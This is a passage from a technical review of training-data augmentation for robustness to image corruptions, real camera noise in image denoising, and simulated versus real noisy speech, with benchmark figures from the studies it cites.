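| Clean images only | 76.1 | 77 | 80 | 78 | 78 | 66 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.5 | 75.9 | 64 | 46 | 72 | 75 | 69 |
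| Style transfer | 74.6 | 69 | 66 | 69 | 68 | 65 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 65 | 67 | 59 | 69 | 65 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 60 | 49 | 65 | 64 | 58 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 54 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 54 |
| Adversarial noise, 1×1 | 76.0 | 62 | 39 | 72 | 74 | 68 |
| Adversarial noise, 3×3 | 76.1 | 63 | 39 | 73 | 71 | 68 |
| Adversarial noise, 3×3, and style transfer | 74.1 | 61 | 43 | 69 | 60 | 55 |

AugMix and plain Gaussian noise augmentation have almost the same mCE, but AugMix is much better on motion blur, while Gaussian noise augmentation is much better on the noise corruptions. When the three noise corruptions are excluded, AugMix averages 50.4% accuracy, three points more than any of the noise methods used alone.

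DeepAugment is the only single method here that greatly improves performance on all four corruptions without losing clean accuracy. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* recommends AugMix and DeepAugment for a related reason: they improve robustness across the frequency spectrum instead of improving it at some frequencies and reducing it at others.

### Adding waves at every frequency

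Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, cover the spectrum directly. Their program adds a wave pattern to each colour channel of a training image:

$$x'_c=\mathrm{clip}\big(x_c+s_c\,A_{f,\omega}\big),\qquad A_{f,\omega}(u,v)=R\,\sin\!\big(2\pi f(u\cos\omega+v\sin\omega-\pi/4)\big)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the coordinates in the image, $f$ is the frequency of the wave and $\omega$ is its direction. The program draws $f$ and $\omega$ from uniform distributions, separately for each channel. $R$ scales the wave to length one, and the strength $s_c$ comes from an exponential distribution, which gives many weak waves and a few strong ones.

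The striped images differ so much from ordinary ones that they disrupt batch normalisation, which rescales a network's signals using their average and spread over a batch. Vaish and colleagues therefore give the striped images their own normalisation layers during training and average the losses on the two kinds of image. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-18 scored 32.9% without waves, 33.3% with waves and shared normalisation, and 35.9% with waves and separate normalisation. Adding waves lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points with shared normalisation and by 0.7 points with separate normalisation.

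A ResNet-50's accuracy improved more, from 39.2% to 46.2% on corrupted images and from 75.6% to 76.5% on clean ones, using about twice the computation of standard training. Adding the waves to other augmentations also raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, from 43.4% to 50.6% with AugMix and from 49.2% to 53.9% with PRIME, which applies random changes to an image's frequencies, geometry and colours.

Vaish and colleagues also present Fourier heat maps that show lower sensitivity, especially at middle and high frequencies. These maps are weak evidence here, and less informative than the benchmark scores, because they measure errors on images with a single added wave, the same kind of image the network was trained on.

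### Learned weather and selected filters

A network can learn to imitate a corruption that the developer knows to expect. *From Snow to Rain* (January 2026) tests this on traffic signs in 14 classes. A generator takes a clean picture and a list of numbers $z$ that describes the weather, and outputs the same sign in snow or rain. Training can use a random $z$, the most harmful of ten random ones, or a $z$ made more harmful over ten optimisation steps.

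In the heaviest snow, classifiers trained on heavy generated snow scored about 76% with all three choices, while the plainly trained classifier scored below 70%. Accuracy was lower in heavy rain, where the plainly trained classifier scored 57.9% and those trained on heavy generated rain scored between 59.2% and 62.8%. Training on milder rain raised accuracy in the heaviest test rain to 66.1% with random $z$ and 70.2% with optimised $z$. Random $z$ needs only one call to the generator per image, and its disadvantage was statistically significant only for accuracy in rain.

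AugMix did worse than no augmentation in these tests. Its accuracy was about 55% in heavy snow, and in heavy rain it was 29.7%, compared with 57.9% without augmentation. The comparison favours the generators, which had learned the corruptions used in the test, and the experiment left out AugMix's consistency loss. The classifier also had only two convolutional layers and used 32-pixel images. Even so, the drop in heavy rain shows that general-purpose augmentation can seriously harm performance on a particular task.

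Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, published in August, diversify the network's filters instead of its training images. They found that some features change much less than others when an image is corrupted, and that the stable ones become rarer in deeper layers. Their method acts on the first stage of the network, during the first five epochs:

1. After each epoch, it compares the filters' outputs on clean and corrupted images and remembers the set of filters with the best score. The score rewards stability and, as training goes on, gives credit to later filters, which tend to distinguish the classes better.
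2. At the end, it keeps the more stable half of the filters in that set.
3. It replaces the other half with altered copies of the stable ones, made by shuffling their channels and flipping or transposing them.
4. Ordinary training then continues.

Yang and colleagues lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 72.4% this way, but clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. With a modern training recipe that already includes strong augmentation, mCE fell from 66.5% to 61.5% and clean accuracy from 80.7% to 79.5%. The selection step takes only a third of a second in a 38-minute epoch, and the trained network runs as fast as before. However, the method's 3.5-point gain in average accuracy on ImageNet-C is smaller than the gain from fine-tuning with Gaussian noise. Its results on real driving scenes in bad weather were mixed.

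### When more augmentation does not help

Two augmentations that each work alone may not work well together. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, raises accuracy on CIFAR-10-C when used alone. Combining it with AugMix gave 86.7%, less than the 88.8% from AugMix alone. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that images altered this heavily can resemble a different class, making the label wrong. Siedel and colleagues likewise found that their stylised images work well with TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation at a random strength, but not with some other common methods.

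Gains also shrink as the training set becomes more varied. On CIFAR-10-C, the added waves raised a ResNet-18's accuracy by 14.6 points over standard training, 3.5 over AugMix and 0.8 over PRIME. A small transformer trained with PRIME on CIFAR-100 gained nothing from them. The gains from DeepAugment and AugMix, however, mostly add up. DeepAugment lowers the mCE by 16.3 points, AugMix by 11.4, and the two together by 23.1, but the combination's clean accuracy is 1.7 points lower than that of AugMix alone.

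Some combinations of augmentations reduce the average corruption error but increase the error on one corruption. Adding style transfer to AugMix lowered the mCE from 68.4% to 64.9%, but the corruption error on zoom blur rose from 66% to 72% and clean accuracy fell by 2.8 points. The higher error on zoom blur would matter to a developer whose camera moves towards its subject.

Making training images as hard as possible does not replace making them varied. Standard adversarial training finds the most damaging small change to each image and trains the network on the changed image. Rusak and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained this way, and it scored 29.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, ten points below the ordinary network. On fog, it scored 5.8%, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary network.

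Published gains may also fail to reappear in a new setting. AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE by about 12 points in the original study, but by only 4.7 points when Vaish and colleagues trained their own and 3.9 when Yang and colleagues did. Yang and colleagues trained for 90 epochs instead of the original 180, which may explain part of the difference. They also used a standard software module that alters the images but doesn't include the consistency loss. With ResNet-18, AugMix reduced accuracy from 32.9% to 31.5% on corrupted images and from 68.9% to 65.2% on clean ones. A developer can check for this by adding one augmentation at a time and comparing each new model with a control.

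### Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

To avoid training on the test corruptions, AugMix excludes operations that change contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and uses no noise or blur. But an operation can have a different name from a test corruption and still produce similar images. Rusak and colleagues point out that posterised images look much like strongly compressed JPEG images, since both replace smooth gradations with flat patches.

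This particular resemblance seems to have mattered little. Random policies built from the AugMix operations, including posterising, cut the corruption error on JPEG compression from 80% to 72%. They cut the error just as much on Gaussian noise, which none of the operations imitates.

The mixing step is more suspicious because its effects resemble some of the benchmark's corruptions. Averaging several shifted copies of a picture gives a ghosted image similar to motion blur, and the benchmark makes its zoom blur by averaging enlarged copies. Averaging also lowers contrast. Between the random policies alone and full AugMix, the corruption error fell from 82% to 66% on motion blur, from 81% to 66% on zoom blur and from 75% to 58% on contrast. These drops of 15 to 17 points are much larger than the three to six points on the noise and weather corruptions. The consistency loss may have contributed,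 but it is hard to see why it would help most with these three.

Even the corruptions that the benchmark reserves for tuning overlap with the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues trained on one of them, speckle noise, and raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 46.4%. Averaging their scores for each corruption gives a gain of about 27 points on the three test noises and about two on the other twelve corruptions, so the noises account for roughly three quarters of the overall gain.

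In other cases, the training augmentations plainly overlap with the test corruptions. Vaish and colleagues mark their TrivialAugment results because some of its operations also occur in ImageNet-C. Siedel and colleagues also use TrivialAugment, and CIFAR-10-C has the same types of corruption as ImageNet-C, so their 93.54% result may partly reflect corruptions that the network had in effect already seen.

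Comparing the names of augmentations and test corruptions is therefore not enough to keep training and test separate. A better method is to place strongly augmented training images beside corrupted test images and look for pairs that are hard to tell apart. The developer can then check whether the gains are concentrated on the corruptions in those pairs and report the average with and without them.

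## Matching the noise of real cameras

The gap between synthetic and real noise is easiest to measure in image denoising, where a network receives a noisy picture and has to return the clean one. Developers usually train a denoiser by adding noise to clean pictures with a program, so the training is noise augmentation with the clean picture in place of a label. The usual score, PSNR, comes straight from the mean squared error (MSE) between the output and the clean picture. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

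$$\mathrm{PSNR}=-10\log_{10}(\mathrm{MSE})$$

A gain of 3 decibels (dB) therefore halves the squared error, and a gain of 10 cuts it to a tenth.

### How camera noise differs from Gaussian noise

In *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, Plötz and Roth (2017) model the raw value $x$ that a sensor records at a pixel of true brightness $y$ as

$$x=\mathrm{clip}(y+\epsilon),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\;\beta_1 y+\beta_2)$$

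The term $\beta_1y$ is the variance of the shot noise, which grows with brightness. The constant $\beta_2$ is the variance of the noise from the electronics. $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ depend mainly on the sensor and the ISO setting, which controls how strongly the camera amplifies the signal.

Suppose a sensor pixel collects 100 photons at full brightness, so that $\beta_1=0.01$, and the electronics add noise with a standard deviation of one photon, so that $\beta_2=0.0001$. At a brightness of 0.5, the variance is $0.005+0.0001=0.0051$, so the standard deviation is 0.071. The table repeats this calculation for a dark and a bright pixel.

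| True brightness | Standard deviation in the raw data | As a share of brightness | Standard deviation after a tone curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 33% | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 14% | 0.047 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 11% | 0.046 |

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.071 at every pixel would be right for the mid-grey pixel, but more than twice as strong as it should be for the dark pixel and about a quarter too weak for the bright one.

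The last column shows why the formula applies only to raw data. Before saving a picture, the camera's software brightens the shadows with a tone curve, approximated here by raising each value to the power 1/2.2. The curve stretches differences between dark values and compresses differences between bright ones, so the noise ends up strongest in the shadows.

Clipping also sets negative values to zero, so only the upward half of a black pixel's noise remains. In this example, the pixel's average recorded value is 0.004 instead of 0, and averaging many photographs would not remove the error.

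Camera processing also correlates the noise in nearby pixels. Each sensor pixel records only one colour, and software fills in the other two from the surrounding pixels, a step called demosaicing. In the simplest version, a missing green value is the average of its four green neighbours. The noise in that average has a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in each neighbour, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two always vary together. Smoothing, sharpening and JPEG compression also change the correlation. In finished pictures from five smartphones, Shang and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.46 between the noise at adjacent pixels.

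Correlated noise is harder to remove by averaging. The average of two neighbouring pixels has half the noise variance of one pixel if the noise is white, but 73% if the correlation is 0.46. The remaining noise forms small blotches, which a network trained on white noise can easily treat as image detail.

### Two datasets of real photographs

For a long time, researchers tested denoisers on synthetic noise because a noisy photograph normally has no clean counterpart. Plötz and Roth made matched pairs by photographing each scene twice from a tripod. They took one photograph with a low ISO and a long exposure, so it had very little noise. For the other, they used an ISO $n$ times higher and an exposure $n$ times shorter, which kept the brightness the same but added much more noise.

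The two photographs still differed slightly, so Plötz and Roth masked moving objects by hand, corrected small shifts and differences in brightness, and removed slow changes in the lighting. The resulting Darmstadt Noise Dataset (DND) has 50 scenes from four cameras, ranging from a smartphone to a full-frame model.

BM3D beat several newer denoisers on DND's real photographs, although they had appeared to beat it on Gaussian noise. BM3D is a classical method from the 2000s that needs no training. It finds similar patches within a picture, stacks them and filters each stack as a whole. The newer methods included TNRD, whose filters are learned from examples. *RENOIR* (2014), which describes an earlier set of low-light photographs, had already found that rankings from synthetic noise did not hold for real noise. Plötz and Roth also found that consumer cameras produce much weaker noise than researchers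 usually assumed, so the earlier tests had used noise that was too strong as well as the wrong kind.

However, in *Chaining Identity Mapping Modules for Image Denoising* (2017), a network trained on synthetic noise came first on DND, with BM3D second.

Smartphones have small sensors and apertures, so their pictures are noisier than those from larger cameras. *A High-Quality Denoising Dataset for Smartphone Cameras* (Abdelhamed, Lin and Brown, 2018) introduced the Smartphone Image Denoising Dataset (SIDD). It has about 30,000 noisy pictures of ten scenes, taken with five phones under different lighting, and an estimated clean version of each. According to the project's page, *Smartphone Image Denoising Dataset*, networks trained with these clean versions as targets did better than those trained with low-ISO photographs as targets. SIDD is large enough for training as well as testing, and most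 later work uses it.

### Overfitting to the noise level

Some of the failure comes from the strength of the noise rather than its type. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that denoisers trained on a range of Gaussian noise strengths do badly as soon as the strength leaves that range. They traced this to the additive constants, or biases, in the network's layers.

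A network of ReLU units is a patchwork of linear pieces, so for any particular noisy picture $y$ its output has the form

$$f(y)=A_y\,y+b_y$$

The matrix $A_y$ takes weighted sums of the noisy pixels, and $b_y$ is the combined effect of all the biases. Both depend on which units are active. Mohan and colleagues measured $b_y$ at different noise strengths. It was small within the training range, where the weighted sums produced nearly all of the output, but it grew sharply outside that range, where performance also collapsed.

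They then removed every additive constant, including those in batch normalisation. Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$, and without constants the same holds for the whole network:

$$f(\alpha y)=\alpha f(y)$$

Denoising researchers usually give noise strength on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files, where 90 corresponds to 0.35 on a scale of 0 to 1. Dividing every pixel value in a picture with noise of strength 90 by nine gives a much fainter picture with noise of strength 10. A bias-free network has to treat the two pictures alike, so what it learns about faint detail in weak noise also applies to strong detail in strong noise.

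Bias-free networks trained only on noise strengths from 0 to 10 worked well at 90, while the same networks with biases failed. This held for four architectures, and removing the biases did not hurt performance within the training range. Mohan and colleagues say their observations show that biases prevent this generalisation, but do not fully explain why the networks generalise so well without them.

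Removing the bias terms is easy, but it solves a narrow problem. Bias-free networks trained on Gaussian noise also handled uniform noise, which is likewise uncorrelated between pixels. When the images were blurred as well as noisy, the networks worked at new noise levels but not with new amounts of blur. None of these tests used the correlated noise found in processed photographs.

### Recognising the noise instead of the picture

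Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023) give a broader explanation in *Masked Image Training for Generalizable Deep Image Denoising*. A denoiser can lower its training loss by learning what pictures look like or what the noise looks like. They argue that the noise is simpler, so the network learns to recognise and subtract it, and fails when the noise changes. This resembles a shortcut, except that recognising the noise is part of the task.

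To test the idea, they trained SwinIR, a transformer for image restoration, on microscope pictures of stained tissue with Gaussian noise. The network also removed Gaussian noise from ordinary photographs, which it should have done badly if it had learned to reconstruct tissue. The result is suggestive, but tissue and photographs both contain edges and smooth areas, and a network that had learned about those would also have succeeded.

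Chen and colleagues trained the network so that it could not succeed by recognising the noise alone. They hid most of the pixels during training, and the network had to reconstruct the whole clean picture from the rest. Hiding a random 75% to 85% worked best, because hiding fewer left too much of the noise pattern visible and hiding more lost detail. In use, the network receives complete pictures, and this difference from training made its output too bright. They corrected this by also masking information in the attention layers, where the network combines different parts of the picture.

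They trained on Gaussian noise of strength 15 and tested on other kinds of noise. The table shows results in decibels for the same architecture with and without masking.

| Test noise | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, milder | 27.7 | 30.6 |
| Poisson, stronger | 19.5 | 25.5 |
| Correlated Gaussian, strength 40 | 29.3 | 29.6 |
| Correlated Gaussian, strength 55 | 25.5 | 27.3 |
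| Simulated camera noise | 28.9 | 29.4 |
| Real smartphone noise (ten SIDD pictures) | 32.1 | 33.0 |

Masking helps greatly with strong Poisson noise but much less with real or simulated camera noise. Without masking, DnCNN, a plain convolutional denoiser from 2017, also scored 29.4 on simulated camera noise.

Masking also worsens results on the training noise itself. In a later comparison of pretrained models on Gaussian noise of strength 15, the masked network scored 3.3 to 5.3 dB below the best conventional one, depending on the image set. A developer who knows that the noise in use will match the training noise should not use masking.

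Chen and colleagues also tested training with only two real pairs of noisy and clean photographs. Training on the pairs alone gave 38.4 dB on the ten SIDD pictures. Training on Gaussian noise before the pairs lowered this to 37.1 dB, while masked training on clean pictures before the pairs, with no added noise, raised it to 39.1 dB. The test is small, but it suggests that when real pairs are scarce, a model can gain more from masked training on clean pictures than from training on noise unlike the camera's.

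### Training on pairs of noisy photographs

The most informative comparison of synthetic and real training noise is the cross-test that Shang and colleagues published in September 2026. They used Noise2Noise, a method from 2018 that needs no clean pictures. The network receives one noisy shot $x_1$ of a scene and has to predict another, $x_2$. It cannot predict the new noise in $x_2$, so the best it can do under squared error is to predict the average. If that noise averages to zero and is independent of the first shot,

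$$\mathbb{E}[x_2\mid x_1]=\mathbb{E}[s\mid x_1]$$

where $s$ is the clean scene. The network therefore learns to produce the best estimate of the clean picture without ever seeing one.

Shang and colleagues trained the same network with each of five loss functions, once on 400 photographs with Gaussian noise of strengths 5 to 50 and once on pairs of real shots from 128 SIDD scenes. The table gives the results in decibels.

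| Method | Real noise (SIDD validation pictures) | Gaussian noise, strength 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the noisy pictures) | 23.7 | 14.9 |
| BM3D | 24.9 | 27.3 |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 24.5 to 27.4 | 26.0 to 27.0 |
| Trained on real pairs | 33.1 to 34.6 | 20.1 to 21.0, and 11.2 for one network |

On real noise, the networks trained on real pairs beat BM3D by 8.2 to 9.7 dB. Part of that margin arises because BM3D needs the noise strength as an input, and the program that estimated it assumed white noise and set it too low. Four of the five Gaussian-trained networks also beat BM3D here, so the early finding that learned denoisers lose to it does not hold in general.

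The order reversed on strong Gaussian noise. Four of the networks trained on real pairs scored 5.4 to 6.8 dB below their Gaussian-trained counterparts, and the fifth scored 15.8 dB below. Networks trained on real noise thus overfit to it, just as Gaussian-trained networks overfit to Gaussian noise.

The fifth network had trained on the absolute error, which penalises large mistakes less heavily than the squared error does. On the strong Gaussian noise, it pushed 19% of its output values to the minimum or maximum brightness. Shang and colleagues suggest monitoring this share while the network is in use, as an easy way to detect that the noise has changed. Two loss functions that act like the squared error for small mistakes and like the absolute error for large ones avoided the collapse without clearly performing worse on real noise.

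To separate the effect of the scenes from that of the noise, Shang and colleagues also trained on clean SIDD pictures with added Gaussian noise. With squared error, the network scored 26.5 dB after training on other scenes with Gaussian noise, 31.5 dB after training on SIDD scenes with Gaussian noise, and 34.5 dB after training on SIDD scenes with real noise. Changing the scenes added 5 dB and then changing the noise added 3 dB, but these gains might be different if the noise changed first, which they did not test.

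This result is some evidence against the theory that denoisers learn mainly the noise. If they did, changing the scenes while keeping the same synthetic noise should not have mattered so much. The result also means that a developer who collects better noise but keeps unsuitable pictures may miss most of the available gain.

Noise2Noise depends on the noise being independent between shots. Shang and colleagues checked this across 160 scenes and found a median correlation of 0.026, although the correlation exceeded 0.2 in 11 scenes. Defective pixels and other fixed patterns appear in both shots, so the network learns to keep them, and the developer has to remove them separately.

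Within a single shot, the noise in neighboring pixels is correlated, so a related method, Noise2Void, works poorly. Noise2Void hides a pixel in one noisy picture and trains the network to predict it from the surrounding pixels. In SIDD pictures, those pixels predict part of the hidden pixel's noise as well as its true value, and the network reproduces both. Training this way on real shots gained only 1.8 dB over the noisy input, compared with an average of 10.3 dB for Noise2Noise.

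Resizing images can ruin such a comparison. An early version of the study shrank the SIDD pictures, which averaged out much of the noise and raised their score before denoising from 23.7 to 34.3 dB. The Gaussian-trained networks then appeared to fail catastrophically, although they actually gave a modest improvement. Studies of camera noise should use pictures at their original resolution.

### Physical models of the noise

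A developer who can't collect real pairs can measure the sensor instead. One way is to photograph an evenly lit surface at several brightness levels and calculate the mean and variance of the raw values at each. A straight line fitted to the variance against the mean has slope $\beta_1$ and intercept $\beta_2$. Sensors of the same model are similar enough that one set of measurements per ISO setting works for many devices. The developer can then add noise of the right strength to any clean raw picture.

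Most available photographs are not raw, however. *Unprocessing Images for Learned Raw Denoising*, from 2019, describes how to reverse each step of a camera's processing to turn ordinary internet photographs into synthetic raw training data. A denoiser trained on this data had error rates 14% to 38% lower on DND than the previous best methods. It also worked on cameras that the simulation had not explicitly covered.

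This approach works best when the denoiser can run on raw data, before demosaicing has spread the noise between pixels. Plötz and Roth likewise recommend denoising before the camera's non-linear processing. A model that receives finished pictures needs training pictures whose noise has passed through the same processing. For classifiers too, adding noise to the raw data and then applying demosaicing, the tone curve and compression imitates camera noise more faithfully than adding Gaussian noise to the finished photograph.

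### Generated camera noise

Phone makers rarely publish their processing steps, but a network can learn the noise from examples. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based sRGB Real Noise Generation via Prompt-Driven Noise Representation Learning*, published such a generator in March. It works as follows:

1. An encoder takes the difference between a real noisy picture and its clean version. It compresses this noise into a short code and also extracts features that describe its strength and its correlation between pixels.
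2. A diffusion-type model learns to produce new codes from random numbers, given those features and a clean picture.
3. A decoder combines a new code with the clean picture to make a new noisy picture.

Many earlier generators required the phone model and ISO setting, which pictures from the web often lack. This one infers the necessary information from the noise.

Ko and colleagues trained DnCNN on generated pictures alone and tested it on the SIDD benchmark. It scored 37.55 dB, compared with 37.63 dB for the same network trained on the real pairs. Training on pictures from earlier generators gave between 33.8 and 37.2 dB. On the SIDD validation pictures, training on equal amounts of real and generated pictures gave 38.0 dB, slightly better than the 37.7 dB from training on real pictures alone.

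The gains were larger on other cameras. On two datasets that include pictures from larger cameras, training on generated noise instead of real SIDD pairs raised the score from 36.3 to 37.9 dB (PolyU) and from 35.4 to 38.1 dB (Nam). Ko and colleagues attribute this to the greater amount and variety of generated noise, which keeps the denoiser from fitting the SIDD pairs too closely.

The generator still needs real data. It was trained on 320 pairs of noisy and clean SIDD pictures, and to imitate a new camera it needs some pairs from that camera as input. It is best seen as a way to enlarge a small collection of real pairs. When Ko and colleagues used it this way on pairs from Nam, the score on other Nam pictures rose from 38.9 to 40.4 dB.

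### Architectures that limit what a network can learn

*IDF* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, August 2025) takes the opposite approach and trains on unrealistic noise. Its network replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the three-by-three grid of pixels around it, rather than outputting pixel values directly. The network computes the nine weights for each pixel, which are positive and sum to one. It repeats this process up to ten times, with new weights each time. It also rescales its input to a standard overall magnitude before extracting features, so that a change in noise level affects it less.

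A network that can only average pixels has little capacity to memorise a noise pattern, and it can't shift the brightness because its weights sum to one. Mohan and colleagues had found that their bias-free networks learned to do something similar without being designed to. Each output pixel was a local average with weights that summed to one, taken over a wider area when the noise was stronger.

Kim and colleagues trained their network only on Gaussian noise of strength 15. It scored 32.1 dB on the SIDD validation pictures, compared with 28.7 dB for masked training and 22.5 dB for Restormer, a large transformer. Restormer's score is below the 23.7 dB that Shang and colleagues report for the untouched noisy pictures. On PolyU and Nam, Kim and colleagues' network scored 37.9 and 39.0 dB, slightly below CODE, another transformer. On both datasets, it scored at least as high as a DnCNN that Ko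 and colleagues trained on generated noise, and well above a DnCNN they trained on real smartphone pairs.

The restriction lowers accuracy on the training noise, where the network scored 1.9 to 3.2 dB below the best conventional networks. Masking lowers accuracy more.

The network has only about 40,000 weights, and its small size may help. Kim and colleagues conclude that shrinking a conventional network does little to reduce overfitting, but their figures are less clear. A version of Restormer with 40,000 weights scored 27.4 dB on SIDD, nearly 5 dB more than the full model with 26 million. The full model used its published weights, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. The averaging network still scored almost 5 dB higher than the Restormer of equal size.

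Better training noise helped even this architecture. Varying the strength of the Gaussian noise from 15 to 50 and adding Poisson noise raised its SIDD score from 32.1 to 33.0 dB. Training on noise from computer graphics, which appears when rendering software traces too few light rays per pixel, raised it to 34.1 dB but lowered the score on correlated Gaussian noise from 27.9 to 26.1 dB. For CGNet, a conventional network with 119 million weights, the wider range of Gaussian strengths lowered the SIDD score from 27.3 to 25.4 dB. Widening the synthetic noise can therefore hurt performance on real photographs, so models still need to be tested on them.

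### Choosing by the data available

The table lists what each remedy requires. The scores come from different networks with different amounts of training, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Remedy | Data needed | Result on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Physical noise model (*Unprocessing Images for Learned Raw Denoising*) | Clean photographs, sensor measurements and a model of the camera's processing | Error 14% to 38% below the previous best on DND |
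| Real noisy and clean pairs | Static scenes, repeated shots and careful alignment | 36.2 dB (Shang and colleagues) and 37.7 dB (Ko and colleagues) on SIDD |
| Real noisy pairs (Shang and colleagues) | Two aligned shots of each static scene | 33.1 to 34.6 dB on SIDD |
| Generated noise (Ko and colleagues) | Some real noisy and clean pairs, plus clean photographs | 37.6 dB on SIDD |
| Averaging network (Kim and colleagues) | Clean photographs with Gaussian noise | 32.1 dB on SIDD |

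Two shots per scene are easy to take with a single fixed camera, such as one on an inspection line, and Shang and colleagues needed only about 16 minutes on a consumer graphics card to train each network. This method doesn't work with moving subjects or handheld cameras, because the scene changes between shots. In those cases, a measured noise model is the natural choice if raw data are available, and a generator is the natural choice if the developer has at least some pairs of noisy and clean images.

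If the camera is unknown, training on real pairs from a few phones may work less well than it seems to, as the results on PolyU and Nam show. An architecture that generalises is safer in that case, though it performs somewhat worse on familiar noise. Whichever remedy the developer picks, the test set should include pictures from a camera not used in training. SIDD's training and validation pictures come from the same phones, so a high score on them doesn't rule out overfitting to those phones.

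## Matching real noise in speech and text

A photographer can take both a noisy and a clean picture of the same still scene, but a speaker can't repeat a sentence exactly, so engineers usually make noisy speech by adding noise to clean recordings. Typing errors are even easier to imitate, since a program only has to change a few letters. In both speech and text, only some imitations prepare a model for real noise.

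### How engineers simulate noisy speech

The standard recipe starts with clean speech $s$, recorded close to the mouth in a quiet room, and adds echoes and background noise $n$:

$$y(t)=r(t)+g\,n(t),\qquad r(t)=\sum_{\tau}h(\tau)\,s(t-\tau)$$

The function $h$ is the room's impulse response, which is what the microphone would record if someone made a very short click where the speaker stands. The recording would contain the click, then its reflections from the walls. The sum, called a convolution, replaces every instant of the speech with a scaled copy of this pattern and adds up the copies.

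The factor $g$ sets the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

$$g=\frac{\mathrm{RMS}(r)}{\mathrm{RMS}(n)}\,10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$$

RMS, the root mean square, measures the typical size of a signal. If the speech and the noise start with the same RMS and the target SNR is 10 decibels, $g$ is 0.316, which leaves the noise with a tenth of the speech's power. Training programs usually draw a new SNR and a new stretch of noise for each example.

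The recipe leaves out several features of real recordings. It keeps $h$ fixed, although people turn their heads and walk around. It also treats the speech and the noise as unrelated, but people raise their voices in noise, which changes the pitch, the length of the vowels and the balance of frequencies as well as the volume. Making a calm studio recording louder does not reproduce the other changes. The formula also only adds and scales, whereas a real microphone may distort loud sounds and a phone's software may filter the result.

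### CHiME-3 and an enhancer that made recognition worse

CHiME-3, a dataset from a speech recognition challenge, contains both real and simulated noisy speech. For the real part, people in a booth, on a bus, in a cafeteria, at a street junction and in a pedestrian area read newspaper sentences to a tablet with six microphones. The simulated part combines clean readings with background noise from the same project. It uses filters that change over time and are derived from the real recordings, which makes the simulation more careful than the basic recipe. The training set has 7,138 simulated and 1,600 real utterances.

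Zhang, Zorilă and colleagues (2022), in *On monoaural speech enhancement for automatic recognition of real noisy speech*, used this dataset to train an enhancer, a network that removes noise before the speech reaches a recogniser. They measured the recogniser's word error rate,

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substituted, deleted and inserted words and $N$ is the number of words actually spoken. The table gives results on the real test recordings.

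| Enhancer's training data | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No enhancer | 18.9 |
| Simulated speech, with clean speech as the target | 21.2 |
| Real noisy speech, with no clean targets | 21.8 |
| Both, with no clean targets | 18.4 |
| Both, with clean targets for the simulated speech | 17.4 |

The enhancer trained on simulated speech made recognition worse, even though the simulation used noise from the right places. On a second set of real recordings, the error rate was 11.1% with or without the enhancer.

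Part of the problem was that the recogniser had trained on clean, simulated and real noisy speech but never on the enhancer's output, so it had adapted to the noise but not to the distortions the enhancer introduced. Mixing the enhanced speech with an equal amount of the unprocessed recording hides some of these distortions. In Zhang and colleagues' best system, this step lowered the error rate from 15.8% to 15.1%.

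Real noisy speech has no clean version to serve as a target, so the enhancer learned from it through mixture invariant training. This method adds a recording of background noise to one of noisy speech. The network splits the sum into three signals, and training rewards it when those signals can be grouped to rebuild the two original recordings. This teaches the network to separate sounds without giving it examples of clean speech, which may be why real recordings alone didn't help.

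Adding a small amount of either kind of data to the other reduced errors substantially. With 39 hours of simulated speech, adding about 3 hours of real recordings cut the error rate from 21.2% to 17.2%, and using all 19 hours of real recordings cut it only slightly further, to 16.8%. Adding 3 hours of simulated speech to the 19 real hours cut the error rate from 21.8% to 18.0%, and adding more continued to help, up to the 75 hours available.

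The recogniser achieved 18.9% with no enhancer, so the improvement from 21.2% to 17.2% leaves it only 1.7 points better than using none. The real training recordings came from the same collection as the test recordings, so the experiment doesn't show that 3 hours of recordings from one set of places would be enough for another.

### A simulation that tracked real recordings

Careful simulation can come much closer to reality, at least for echoes. In *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition*, Ravanelli, Svaizer and Omologo (2016) had four people read 272 newspaper sentences from various positions in an apartment living room, then read the same sentences in a recording studio. The researchers used a loudspeaker in the apartment to measure an impulse response for every position and direction the speakers had used. They then passed the studio speech through these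 responses to create a simulated copy of the whole test set.

They tested six recognisers, ranging from a simple statistical model to a neural network, on both real and simulated speech. With a single microphone, the error rates on the two differed by an average of about 6% in relative terms. The neural network got 12.0% of words wrong on the real recordings and 13.2% on the simulated ones, a relative difference of 10%. Some difference is unavoidable because people never read a sentence the same way twice.

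The simulated test set alone was also enough to choose the better method. Combining the signals from six ceiling microphones cut the neural network's error rate from 12.0% to 10.7% on real speech and from 13.2% to 11.6% on simulated speech.

The image method avoids the work of measuring a room's echoes by computing them from the room's dimensions, as if it were an empty box. Ravanelli and colleagues improved this method by making the simulated speaker project sound mainly forwards, as a person does. Even so, training the neural network with computed echoes instead of measured ones raised its error rate on real speech from 12.0% to 16.3%.

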